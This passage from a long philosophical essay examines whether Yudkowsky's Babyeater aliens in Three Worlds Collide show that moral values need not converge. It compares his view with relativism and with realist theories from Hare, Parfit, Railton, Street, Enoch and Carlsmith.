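### One sentence, three views

Suppose a human says "Eating children is good", and a Babyeater says something in its own language that the translation program renders in the same words. Yudkowsky's theory, speaker relativism and moral realism differ in how they assess the two statements.

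According to speaker relativism, a moral sentence is true if it fits the speaker's standards. The realist in the table thinks that eating children is wrong and that the alien word means "good".

| View | Said by a human | Said by a Babyeater | Do both make the same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's theory | False | True, but "good" is a mistranslation | No |
| Speaker relativism | False | True | No |
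| Moral realism | False | False | Yes |

Yudkowsky and the speaker relativist agree about which statements are true, but differ over how to translate the Babyeaters' moral word. For the relativist, "good" works like "here". If a woman in Leeds says "It is raining here" and a man in Madrid says the same in Spanish, one may be right and the other wrong, but "here" is still the correct translation. For Yudkowsky, the alien word is more like the German *Gift*, which means "poison". A German chemist who writes *Gift* on a bottle is making a claim about poison, not a false claim about presents. A Babyeater who learned English properly would say that eating children is not good, and that it intends to keep doing it.

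A cruder relativism judges an act by the standards of whoever performs it. On that view, a human can truthfully say that the Babyeaters do nothing wrong, which is roughly what the Master of Fandom was about to say when Lady Sensory slapped him. But Yudkowsky and a speaker relativist can both say that what the Babyeaters do is wrong, and can try to stop it.

### Missionaries, twins and Babyeaters

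Philosophers have long used cases like this to test theories of moral language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) begins with the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because one person thinks good what another thinks bad. If Yudkowsky's theory is right, the Babyeaters are not an example of such disagreement, because their word doesn't mean "good" and so they don't think that eating children is good.

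But this account may be too convenient. R. M. Hare described a similar meeting in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives their equivalent of "good". He applies the word to people who are meek and gentle and don't collect many scalps. The cannibals apply it to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. If the word just described the people each side applies it to, the missionary would mean something like "gentle" and the cannibals something like "rich in scalps", and they wouldn't be contradicting each other. Hare thought this was plainly wrong. The cannibals understand that the missionary is commending people, and are puzzled only by whom he commends. Hare concluded that "good" is mainly used to commend, and that this shared use makes the two words translations of each other.

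By Hare's test, the program was right to translate the Babyeaters' word as "good". They use it to praise a ship that held its fire. It is their most general term of praise, and they tie it to honour and punishment much as humans do. When they appeal to the humans to eat children, they also behave like people who think they are in a dispute.

In 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons constructed a harder case by adapting Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Putnam held that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to their liquid and ours to H₂O. A visitor from Earth who learned the chemistry would conclude that the two words differ in meaning and would see nothing left to argue about.

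On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" to decide what to do and to judge one another, just as we do, but different properties govern their use of the words. Suppose our use depends on how much good an act's consequences do, and theirs on whether the act conforms to certain duties. The twins are also slightly more prone to guilt and slightly less prone to sympathy. If moral words worked like "water", the two peoples would be talking about different things, but Horgan and Timmons expect most readers to feel that they disagree with each other about what is right. Horgan and Timmons were arguing against realists who held that moral words refer to whatever properties govern their use, but the example is just as awkward for Yudkowsky's account.

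Yudkowsky has a partial answer, which is that people can conflict in what they believe or in what they want to happen. Two friends may agree on every fact about the food and still conflict because one wants to eat at home and the other wants to go out. Humans and Babyeaters conflict in what they want to happen to each child in the pen. Yudkowsky does not deny this, since he says they would agree that different considerations move them. He denies only that they also have conflicting beliefs about one subject called morality.

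The intuition behind Moral Twin Earth is also weaker for stranger creatures. Few people would say that a machine built only to make paperclips disagrees with them about morality, because it neither blames anyone nor feels guilty. The Babyeaters are much closer to the twins than to the machine. They have shame, loyalty and a notion of reasonable mistakes, which is why the translation "good" seems so natural.

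Whether two species disagree or talk past each other may depend on the topic. If the pebble-sorters met a species that builds only odd-numbered heaps, both would approve of 7, 11 and 13 and reject 8, but they would differ on 9, which is odd but not prime. If an odd-sorter built a heap of 221 to please the pebble-sorters, they could correct it by pointing out that 221 is 13 times 17, but that argument wouldn't make it give up odd heaps of its own. Yudkowsky allowed something similar for humans when he wrote that two people can argue about an issue if their standards are similar enough to give the same answer on it. Humans and Babyeaters could then disagree about whether it is good to fire on strangers, but talk past each other about the winnowing.

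The children in the pen are in equal danger whichever translation is right. The argument about moral convergence also holds under either translation, because its conclusion can be that neither evolution nor intelligence guarantees that minds will want the same things.

### Is this relativism?

Many of Yudkowsky's readers thought he was a relativist who disliked the label. Ord told him that people commonly describe his position as moral relativism or, more technically, moral anti-realism. In the thread on strong moral realism, a critic said the theory is relativist because it refers to particular agents, namely humans. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that this constitutes relativism, and deny that I am a relativist."

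Yudkowsky can deny that he is a relativist because his moral standard doesn't refer to humans. Asked why we should save children rather than eat them, he answered, "Because children shouldn't die, they should live and be happy and have fun." He said that humans find this reason compelling, but that it is not a fact about humans. A relativist would have to say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them, and Yudkowsky rejects that.

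The comparison with arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's account. English speakers determined that the word "prime" refers to 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but not that 7 has no divisors except itself and 1. In the same way, human history explains why "right" names one standard rather than another, but it does not make it true that the standard favours saving children.

A rigid designator is a word that keeps the same reference when we talk about imaginary situations. For example, "water" still refers to H₂O when we describe a world whose lakes contain something else. Several readers took Yudkowsky to be saying that "right" works the same way, but he said in 2012 that he didn't see it that way. He cares about fairness itself, not the word "fair", and if someone attaches the word to something else, they have changed the subject. Still, rigid designation explains fairly well why his theory gives the verdict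 it does about the murder pill.

His most persistent critics accepted all this without changing their minds. One said that a relativist calls any standard a morality if it compels some agent on reflection, while Yudkowsky reserves the name for the standard that compels humans. On this view, they disagree about a definition but agree about what exists. Yudkowsky's theory does pass the realist's test, which 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) illustrates with the claim that abusing children for fun would be wrong even if everyone thought it was right. But a Babyeater's theory passes the same kind of test, since eating children would be "good" even if every Babyeater disapproved. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that either standard has any authority over creatures who follow the other.

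Yudkowsky prefers to call himself a moral cognitivist, someone who thinks moral statements are true or false. The label fits him, though it also fits many relativists. Whether he is also a realist depends on which parts of realism matter most. He thinks people can be wrong about morality, even all of them at once, but he gives up the hope that every intelligent creature has reason to care about it, which for many people was the point of being a realist. Others hold similarly borderline views, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, many philosophers think moral properties depend significantly on minds but are reluctant to call their views anti-realist.

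### Why our standard?

Once both species understand the situation, a Babyeater can mirror Yudkowsky's argument by saying that eating children is good, that this is a fact of logic and not about Babyeaters, and that humans are unfortunately moved by something else. Critics in the thread called this the "chauvinism" objection. They asked why, of all the standards a mind could have, Yudkowsky should single out the one humans happen to have.

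Yudkowsky discusses the objection in *By Which It May Be Judged* with an imaginary machine called Clippy, which wants only to maximize paperclips. He says it really is better to do what is right than to make paperclips, because "better" names an ordering that puts life above paperclips. He says we are also justified in keeping our own sense of what is better, because "justified" belongs to the human standard too. Instead of justification, Clippy looks for something Yudkowsky calls "clippyflurph", and finds that saving lives has none. If someone protests that preferring our standard is arbitrary, he answers that "arbitrary" means lacking a justification, and that making the universe into paperclips is what lacks one.

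Yudkowsky compares what fixes the meaning of moral words to the axioms of arithmetic, which fix what we are talking about when we talk about numbers. In his example, three people find a pie that belongs to nobody. Yancy thinks each should have a third, and Zaire wants all of it. Xannon suggests that a fair division should account for what everyone thinks is fair. But if "fair" just meant "what everyone thinks is fair", there would be nothing for them to have thoughts about. Yudkowsky says that a third each is fair, and that he isn't imposing this on Zaire any more than mathematicians impose arithmetic on people who would like to count differently.

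Yudkowsky knows that this reply is circular, but he thinks such circularity is unavoidable, because anyone who judges a standard has to use some standard to do it. To meet the objection, he would have to rank human and Babyeater values from a position that favours neither. That ranking would need its own standard, and someone could ask why we should follow that one. Even if a great light announced that pain is better than happiness, he says, we would still have to decide whether to obey.

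This is a good reason not to give up one's values merely because another species has different ones. Symmetry alone gives humans no reason to stop caring about the children, since "treat both standards equally" is itself a moral demand, and neither standard has to include it. Akon can order a rescue without proving that the Babyeaters have made a mistake.

Yudkowsky's account doesn't remove what bothered the critics. People usually think a murderer is failing to respond to something that ought to move him. Yudkowsky can say that it ought to move the Babyeaters too, but on his theory this only repeats that eating children is wrong by the standard "ought" names. He can't point to anything the Babyeaters have failed to understand. A realist would say they have failed to understand something, and would then have to explain what it is.

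### Spaniards and slaveholders

One objection is that if we can say Babyeaters mean something else by "good", we can say the same of anyone whose morals we dislike. A critic in the thread rewrote Yudkowsky's remark with Spaniards in place of the aliens. In the parody, morality is about protecting freedoms, so the Spaniards aren't wrong about morality. They are talking about "familydutyhonoring", and the dictionary translation of *ética* as "ethics" is a mistake. In another version, a defender of slavery explains that morality is about the proper relationship between the races, and that abolitionists are merely experts on "abolitionism".

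The parodies work because nobody believes that slaveholders and abolitionists were discussing different subjects. Yudkowsky didn't believe it either. In August 2008 he had described an argument about abortion between Bob and Sally. To disagree, they need a common subject that at least one of them can be wrong about, and he thought they could reasonably assume they had one. Each expects that most humans would come to agree given the same facts and arguments. If that expectation were false, Bob and Sally would be mistaken in thinking that they disagreed. He warned that it is extreme to tell another human that there is nothing to argue about, and advised against it.

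So his test for a shared subject is roughly whether knowledge and argument could bring the two sides to agree. Slaveholders and abolitionists pass if the slaveholders were wrong about the people they enslaved, or were ignoring principles they already held. The Spaniards pass easily. The test is reasonable, but it makes the meaning of a word depend on how a very long argument would end, which no speaker knows.

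This theory of meaning also weakens Yudkowsky's claim about the Babyeaters. Suppose premise 2 is false and the Babyeaters would conclude, after long reflection, that their love for their children should win. By Yudkowsky's test, they and the humans would then have been talking about the same thing all along, and the program's translation would have been right. He can call the translation an error only if he already knows that reflection wouldn't change the Babyeaters' minds, so the theory doesn't support premise 2.

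### The treaty

Another objection concerns the practical use of "should." One participant imagined a human telling a Babyeater, "We should sign a treaty banning the development and use of antimatter weapons." If "should" refers to the human standard, the human is saying only that signing would be morally right, which doesn't interest the Babyeater. Yet this seems to be exactly what a negotiator would say. The same participant imagined one murderer telling another that they should dump the body in the river. It would be strange to reply that the speaker has made a factual error.

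A defender of Yudkowsky answered that a good treaty meets both standards. Given that the other side exists and has weapons, signing is the right thing for humans to do and the "babyeating" thing for Babyeaters to do. The negotiator can say "Let us sign", and each side will sign for its own reasons.

The objector accepted this account of why both would sign but rejected the change of wording, because English speakers would naturally say "We should sign", and a theory of what "should" means ought to allow that. Someone else proposed that the word has two uses. The moral "should" refers to the human standard, while the "should" of rationality refers to what would serve the aims of those addressed. On this proposal, the negotiator and the murderer are both using the second.

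This seems to be the best solution, and ordinary English supports it. We can say that a burglar in a film should have worn gloves without approving of burglary. Yudkowsky would have to give up the suggestion that "should" always refers to morality, but he could keep his account of its moral use. He would also have to accept that a creature can be perfectly rational and have no reason to be moral. Kantian philosophers deny this, but he had already disagreed with them when he argued that there are no universally compelling arguments.

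The two uses can lead to different conclusions about the treaty. A ban on antimatter weapons might prevent a war that would kill billions, but it might also protect a civilization that goes on eating its children. The choice is easy for the Babyeaters if they want to survive. Humans, however, have to decide whether signing is right, and proof that it serves both parties' interests would not settle that.

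### How far do humans agree?

Writing right(x) = S(human, x) assumes that there is one human standard. If there are many, "right" means different things when different people use it, and two humans could differ in the same way that Yudkowsky thinks humans and Babyeaters do. A reader who knew academic metaethics complained that Yudkowsky assumed that human values would converge without really arguing for it.

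His nearest thing to an argument is in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). A complex adaptation, such as an eye or an emotion, needs many genes that work together. Suppose it needs six, and that each is present in a fraction p of the population, independently of the others. A child who inherits at random will have all six with probability

p⁶

If p is 10 per cent, the chance is one in a million. The genes almost never occur together, so natural selection has almost no opportunity to favour the combination. If p is 90 per cent, the chance is about 53 per cent. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only from parts that nearly everyone already has, and in a sexually reproducing species nearly everyone will end up with it. Human variation is like that of birds, which differ in the smoothness of their feathers but all have wings. Tooby and Cosmides defend the same conclusion in *On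 the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, while accepting that genetic variation makes every person unique.

The same reasoning would apply to the Babyeaters if the two parents who build each child from crystal also mix their inherited traits. Humans and Babyeaters would then each be fairly uniform as a species, but nothing would keep the two species alike, which is the pattern Yudkowsky's theory requires.

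Commenters found several weaknesses in the argument. A gene can spread before the genes it depends on are universal, as long as it does no harm without them. Selection can also preserve different types in one population if each does better when it is rare. For example, cheats prosper among trusting people but do worse as they become common, so a small number of them may persist indefinitely. Yudkowsky himself recognizes one exception, which is that males and females can differ in complex ways. He also agreed that the argument doesn't cover ideas and other products of culture, which can differ in many coordinated ways.

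Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that humans have the same emotional capacities, not the same standard. Two people may both feel loyalty and compassion but weigh them so differently that they never agree when the two conflict. Similarly, the surveys of human societies found that nearly all of them held much the same values but ranked them differently.

Yudkowsky was more cautious about moral agreement among humans than his critics sometimes acknowledged. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says only that there is "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" between "neurologically intact humans". The qualification excludes psychopaths, who may be about one person in a hundred. Excluding them is reasonable if psychopathy results from damage. But if it is an evolved strategy, as some researchers suspect, psychopaths are as intact as anyone else and have a different standard. The claim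 also risks being true by definition if the main evidence that someone isn't intact is that no argument would persuade them.

In his exchange with Ord, Yudkowsky conceded a further worry, that even one person might reach a different final view if they heard the same arguments in a different order. Ord asked what we should say if Mary would approve of moving to a second set of values, and would then approve of moving to a third, which she would reject now. Yudkowsky called this progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilization. But if Mary could reach several sets of values, each by steps she would accept, it isn't clear which of them her word "right" refers to now.

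The theory could survive much of this. "Right" might be vague, as "bald" is, and still apply clearly to the plainest cases. Humans disagree about abortion and what loyalty requires, but very few would approve of eating a child who is begging to live, and hardly any of the ways they might change their minds seem to end in approval. The human standard is probably definite enough to determine whether "eating children is good" is true.

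## The reply that the story assumes its conclusion

An author can invent aliens who are persuaded by moral argument as easily as aliens who are not. Suppose someone rewrote the story so that the crew takes up Lady Sensory's suggestion and sends the Babyeaters an argument against the winnowing. The aliens agonize over it for a week, then open the pens. Moral realists might enjoy this version, but it would give nobody else a reason to agree with them. According to the stipulation charge, Yudkowsky's version gives no better reason to agree with him.

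Invented cases can still refute theories. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier attacked the theory that knowledge is justified true belief with a story in which a man called Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. He is right, but only because he gets the job himself and happens to be carrying ten coins. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most readers deny that it is knowledge. Nobody objected that Gettier had made up the details, because everyone agrees that such a thing could happen.

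Yudkowsky's readers disagree about whether a species could think carefully, know all the facts, and still value the winnowing, and he simply writes aliens who do. He doesn't show an argument failing to persuade them, because the crew never sends one. Readers have little evidence that one would fail except the Confessor's remark that he doesn't believe persuasion works that way.

### Who makes the charge

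The charge appears mainly in blog posts and comment threads rather than in published philosophy, and the closest complaints differ slightly from it. After the novella appeared, an anonymous reader reported agreeing with Yudkowsky more than before, and took this for "a sign of manipulation and not of rationality". The economist Robin Hanson, who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, pointed out that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so the order in which they meet dilemmas can change what they believe. He expected Yudkowsky to have chosen dilemmas that would move readers towards his own views, and saw no reason to trust those views over any other novelist's. Yudkowsky quotes both critics in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, which defends using stories in moral argument.

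Hanson and the anonymous reader object to the way the story persuades, while a LessWrong post, *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, objects to its assumption that the species understand one another. Two peoples may clash because their values conflict or because each is too confident that it has understood the other, and nobody in the story can tell which is happening. As a simple check, the post proposes that each species restate the other's position in its own words and have the other rate the restatement for accuracy.

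A commenter replied that this is like asking whether the trolley has brakes. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one, and a person who asks about the brakes is avoiding the question. The reply is fair if the story is only a dilemma about what the crew should do. But in the argument about moral convergence, the conflict of values is a premise, so readers can fairly ask for evidence of it. The commenter also called the translation system essentially a superintelligent AI, but that description does not fit an old program that is only 70 per cent confident very well.

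The check could help settle whether the Babyeaters value eating their children for its own sake or as a sacrifice. The crew could write, "You eat your children because you have nothing more precious to give up. Is that right?"

Yudkowsky admitted that he chose baby-eating aliens before working out how they evolved, but that admission concerns premise 1. The objection to premise 2 would remain even if the biology were flawless.

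### What a story can be evidence for

Yudkowsky had warned against learning from fiction in this way more than a year before he wrote the novella. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually began by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The fallacy, according to a summary of the essay reproduced in MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, is to draw conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction.

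A little probability theory shows why selection matters. Let H be the claim that species like the Babyeaters are common, and let E be the fact that Yudkowsky wrote a story about one. Bayes' theorem gives the odds on H after learning E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

A telescope recording of Babyeaters would be evidence for H, because a telescope would be more likely to record them if they were common. Yudkowsky knew nothing about alien species, so he was just as likely to write the story whether Babyeaters were common or not. The fraction in the first square brackets is therefore 1, and the odds on H don't change. The same calculation applies to the version in which the aliens repent, and to any further novels on either side.

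Babyeater science fiction, with its wise elder aliens, illustrates the fallacy. A Babyeater who learned about the galaxy from these stories would expect nearly every species to eat its children.

Fiction is also bad at conveying large numbers. One well-known puzzle is whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. When Stuart Armstrong argued his side with a short story about the torture victim, Yudkowsky answered that the proper reply would be a separate story for every speck. He tried to send a message of about a thousand lines, each reading "DUST SPECK", but the mailing software blocked it. Readers of the novella have the same difficulty with alien species, because it depicts the Babyeaters vividly and leaves out the kinder species Yudkowsky might have invented.

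He accepts much of this in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*. A story has to be specific where an honest forecast would express uncertainty, and some readers will generalise from it "as though they had actually seen it happen". He still thinks fiction suits short philosophical points, and he makes the bolder claim that Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) was a valid argument against slavery as well as a persuasive one. It made readers feel the suffering of a mother separated from her child, and he thinks sympathy is part of the standard by which humans judge right and wrong. A purely abstract argument might not have engaged that sympathy. He adds that if enslaved people had felt nothing, the book would have deceived everyone it moved. One commenter objected that nearly everybody accepted slavery for thousands of years, though presumably they could sympathise too.

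Even if Yudkowsky is right about Stowe, his defence covers only part of what he wants the Babyeaters to show. The scenes of children fleeing across the rocks can show human readers how horrible the winnowing is by human standards, but not what a Babyeater would conclude after a century of thought. A reader may finish the story feeling sure that the aliens would never listen, but human sympathy is not much help in predicting what an alien mind would do.

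### From conceivable to possible

"Every well-informed, rational mind would reject the winnowing" is a universal claim, so one possible exception would refute it, however rare. The difficulty is showing that the Babyeaters are possible, because a mind can be easy to describe and still be impossible.

David Hume held that nothing we can clearly imagine is absolutely impossible. Antoine Arnauld had already given a reason for doubt in his objections to Descartes in 1641. Someone who knows little geometry can imagine a right-angled triangle that breaks Pythagoras' theorem, but no such triangle is possible. Novels are no more reliable. Fermat's Last Theorem states that the equation

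aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1950 nobody knew whether it was true. One novelist could have written about a mathematician who proves it, and another about a mathematician who finds a solution to the equation. Readers could have followed both books with equal ease, yet one of them described something impossible, as Andrew Wiles's proof showed in the 1990s. The two versions of the Babyeater story could be like this. If reason does require every mind to reject the winnowing, Yudkowsky's version is impossible in a way that readers can't see.

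Philosophers have tried to say when imagination is a good guide to what is possible. David Chalmers, in "Does Conceivability Entail Possibility?" (2002), trusts it only when what we imagine would still seem coherent after ideal reasoning, not just at first. Peter van Inwagen is more sceptical. In "Modal Epistemology" (1998), he considers people who say they can imagine transparent iron. Picturing someone who holds up a clear pane and calls it iron isn't enough, because whether iron could be transparent depends on how its atoms behave, and the picture leaves that out.

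Readers of the novella imagine the Babyeaters roughly as creatures with starships and probability theory who decline to change. They don't imagine them at the end of ideal reflection, because doing so in detail would require working through every relevant argument, including the ones nobody has thought of yet. The story is therefore a fairly good counterexample to the claim that any species capable of advanced science will reject the winnowing, but a weaker one to the claim that any species would reject it after perfect reflection. Gibbard's single-minded Caligula is a better counterexample to the second claim.

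### What an author can't stipulate

*Morality Tales* (2011), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, asks whether there is any "morality fiction", meaning fiction in which morality itself works differently from how its author and readers think it does. Plenty of stories have wicked characters or people with strange customs. But when readers meet a deviant moral view in a story, they may reject it, and if they accept it, they seem to accept it about the real world as well.

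The philosopher Kendall Walton illustrated the difficulty in 1994 with an imagined story whose narrator states that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Readers who will accept dragons or time travel on the author's word won't accept this, and conclude instead that the narrator is a bigot.

Yudkowsky can therefore decide what the Babyeaters believe and do, but he can't make it true in the story that eating the children is right, and he doesn't try. For the same reason, he can't make moral realism false. *What do the baby eaters tell us about ethics?* describes finishing the novella, reading an encyclopedia article on moral naturalism, and failing to find mind-independent moral facts in the story, but no event in the plot could have revealed whether they were there. The charge is therefore best aimed at premise 2, that the Babyeaters' value can survive reflection, and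 not at the story's whole theory of ethics.

### What realists expect of the Babyeaters

Hassan notes in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that many philosophers have argued that moral realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements. A disagreement is fundamental if it would persist between people who are rational, open to new evidence, and fully informed about everything except the moral question itself. On this view, a realist has to expect that the Babyeaters would change their minds under those conditions. But realists disagree about whether they have to accept this view, and about what such a change would involve.

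| Realist view | Would ideally informed Babyeaters judge the winnowing wrong? | Would they stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Yes, if nothing distorts their thinking | Yes, if they are fully rational |
| Boyd | Yes, in the human sense of "wrong" | Only if they care about human goods |
| Railton | Yes, once they count everyone's interests | Only if they care about everyone's interests |
| Pearce | Yes | Yes |
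| Sinhababu | Yes | Only if they have a suitable desire |
| Foot | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| Realism without convergence | Perhaps never | Perhaps never |

Derek Parfit gave agreement an especially large role. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. He conceded that if they still disagreed deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to believe that people can recognise truths about what matters.

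This claim is hard to test on the Babyeaters. If their word for "good" doesn't mean good, as Yudkowsky thinks, they don't use the same concepts and the claim doesn't cover them. Testing it also requires deciding which influences are distorting. A follower of Parfit might say that the adult Babyeaters' enthusiasm for the winnowing is a distortion, since natural selection gave it to them because it helped the tribe. A Babyeater could say the same of human pity, which also evolved. Unless there is a way to recognise a distortion without looking at the conclusion it leads to, any disagreement can be blamed on one, and the claim can't be shown to be false.

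Naturalist realists identify goodness with something that science can study. In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Richard Boyd suggests that it is a cluster of things that meet important human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. People can investigate this cluster and make mistakes about it, as they can with health. A Babyeater scholar could become an expert on human goodness, just as a human vet could learn what keeps a Babyeater healthy. The scholar would agree that the winnowing is wrong in the human sense, but might still eat its children.

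Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) equates what is right with what would be rational from a social point of view that counts the interests of everyone affected equally. The winnowing is wrong by that standard, since the children have a strong interest in staying alive. Railton also describes how societies can learn that a practice is wrong. When a society ignores a group's interests, the group becomes discontented, and its unrest puts pressure on the society to change. This would hardly work among the Babyeaters. The children protest, but they are tiny, and nearly all of them die before they could organise. Those who survive grow up to approve of the practice. Railton can therefore hold that the winnowing is wrong and also explain why the Babyeaters might never find out.

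Hedonist realists think the relevant evidence is the children's pain. David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, holds that badness is part of what pain is like. He thinks creatures tolerate the pain of others because they don't fully grasp it from the outside. If a Babyeater felt everything its child felt during the month in the parent's stomach, he would expect the parent to understand that this was bad and stop. Linking the two nervous systems could test this in principle, but the result might be hard to interpret. The parent might stop only because it was now in agony itself, or it might continue because it now believed the sacrifice was even greater than its ancestors knew.

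Neil Sinhababu reaches hedonism by a different route in "The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism". He argues that people disagree so widely about morality that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. He makes an exception for introspection, which is a good way for people to learn what their own experiences are like and, he thinks, reveals that pleasure is good. If humans met the Babyeaters, his argument would become stronger, because there would be even more disagreement about the rest of morality. But in *Humean Nature* (2017), Sinhababu also defends Hume's view that reasoning can't motivate anyone without a desire they already have. A Babyeater could therefore learn that its child's pain is bad and remain unmoved, unless its love for the child supplied the motive.

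Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) comes closest to supporting the Babyeaters. Foot judges living things by what their kind needs to live well. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't hunt with it is defective. Humans need to be able to rely on promises, so an untrustworthy person is defective too. If ancestral Babyeaters needed the winnowing as wolves need the hunt, a merciful parent was objectively a defective Babyeater. The verdict is less clear once famine is over, because the winnowing no longer meets the need that made it good. Even if it were still good for Babyeaters, humans could accept that and still intervene.

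Other realists make no prediction, because they hold that a moral claim can be true even if the best possible reasoners never discover it. The Babyeaters could therefore never be convinced, and this would cast no doubt on the claim. C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943) offers one explanation of how this might happen. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and thought that human cultures had broadly agreed about it. As Carlsmith explains in an essay on the book, Lewis thought people recognise this law through habits and feelings they acquire in childhood, not through reason alone. A Babyeater who grew up among winnowers would have acquired the wrong habits and feelings, and an argument might not change them in adulthood.

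### Carlsmith's dilemma

Realists who make no prediction avoid the risk that the aliens will prove them wrong, but they have trouble explaining how humans know anything about morality. Carlsmith raises this problem for philosophers who think goodness is objective and lies outside the natural world.

If goodness has no effect on anyone's mind, then people's moral beliefs come from evolution, upbringing and other natural causes. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if those beliefs were also true. Humans would have no more reason to trust their moral intuitions than Babyeaters have to trust theirs. Making the intuitions simpler or more consistent wouldn't help much, because Babyeaters could do the same with theirs.

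Now suppose that minds can detect goodness through reason. This would explain how humans know about it, but aliens can reason too. We expect them to agree with us about mathematics, so we should expect them to agree about morality, at least once both species are wise enough. A realist who accepts this has to predict that the Babyeaters would eventually condemn the winnowing. The novella can't show that this prediction is wrong, but real Babyeaters who had reasoned well for a million years and still ate their children would be strong evidence against it.

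Carlsmith also considers an intermediate position, that wise aliens would know what is good but might not care. A person can accept an argument that they ought to give money away and still keep it. The Babyeaters might likewise agree that the winnowing is wrong and continue it. Carlsmith thinks this position requires a delicate balance, because goodness has to influence minds enough to give them true beliefs but not enough to make them good. He adds that if realists also drop the claim that goodness lies outside nature, their view becomes hard to distinguish from that of Yudkowsky, who also expects informed aliens to know what humans mean by "right" and to be unmoved.

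The two views still describe the Babyeaters differently. On the realist version, they do what they recognise they ought not to do, so one would expect some of the signs that accompany this in humans, such as guilt, excuses and a reluctance to discuss it. On Yudkowsky's version, they live up to the only standard they have ever cared about, and can know all about the human one without embarrassment. The aliens in the novella, who send strangers a long poem in praise of the practice, fit Yudkowsky's description better. This is little evidence for his view, since he invented them, but the same signs would be worth looking for in real aliens.

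The comparison with mathematics may also help the realist. In the essay on Lewis, Carlsmith calls the problem of access the strongest objection to moral realism, but notes that similar puzzles arise about mathematics and consciousness. Numbers, like moral facts, don't seem to affect anyone's brain, yet people know that 7 is prime. If philosophers ever explain how, the explanation might extend to morality. But such an explanation would probably also revive the prediction that aliens will agree with us about morality.

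### Street's Darwinian Dilemma

Sharon Street had posed a similar dilemma from evolutionary biology in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to survive and to look after their children, and it is easy to see why selection would favour creatures who think so. A realist then has to say whether this influence was related to the moral truth.

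If selection had nothing to do with the truth, it has been pushing our values in directions that the truth didn't determine. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get you there only by luck.

If the realist says there is a connection, the obvious explanation is that ancestors who could detect moral truths left more descendants. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks it is a poor one. Parents who valued their children's survival acted in ways that kept more of them alive, and this would have happened even if there were no moral truths, so the explanation doesn't require the parents' belief to be true.

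Street's argument needs only the claim that selection would have given us different values if our ancestors had lived differently, and the behavior of real animals supports that claim. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't theirs, and Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might have felt that such killings were called for. This supports the argument behind the Babyeaters without relying on the novella, though it concerns how moral beliefs begin and not whether reflection would correct them.

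David Enoch gives a leading realist answer in "The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism" (2010). He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures who value what helps them survive, so these creatures will tend to value things that really are good. Their beliefs match the moral truths because both are connected to survival, even though those truths never influenced their evolution.

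Critics, including Street, object that "survival is good" is one of the beliefs that the dilemma calls into question, so Enoch has no right to assume it. He can answer that every defence of a basic way of forming beliefs assumes something that is in question, just as nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them at some point.

The Babyeaters raise a different difficulty, because one of their philosophers could argue, just as Enoch does, that survival is good, that the winnowing helped the tribes survive, and that selection therefore led the Babyeaters to value something good. Enoch can reply that survival is only somewhat good, and that evolution provides only a rough starting point, which reflection can improve. But reflection then has to overturn the Babyeaters' most cherished value while leaving most human values in place. A realist who expects this is again predicting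 that the aliens would come to agree with humans, and Enoch's account of how moral beliefs began doesn't show that they would.

### Who has to prove what

Realists who predict that the Babyeaters would change their moral views on reflection are also stipulating the outcome. Nobody has observed an alien species reflecting for a thousand years, and appealing to ideal reflection doesn't provide that evidence.

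Yudkowsky has made predictions of this kind himself. In the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a reader, Richard Hollerith, said that suffering is unimportant and that the most evil aim he could imagine was to pile as much ordinary matter as possible into giant black holes. Another reader asked Yudkowsky whether Hollerith would change his mind if he knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky thought there was a 95 per cent chance that Hollerith would change his mind under a substantial fraction of the reasonable interpretations of that phrase, and perhaps an 80 per cent chance that he would under most of them. Hollerith called it absurd to pull such numbers out of the air.

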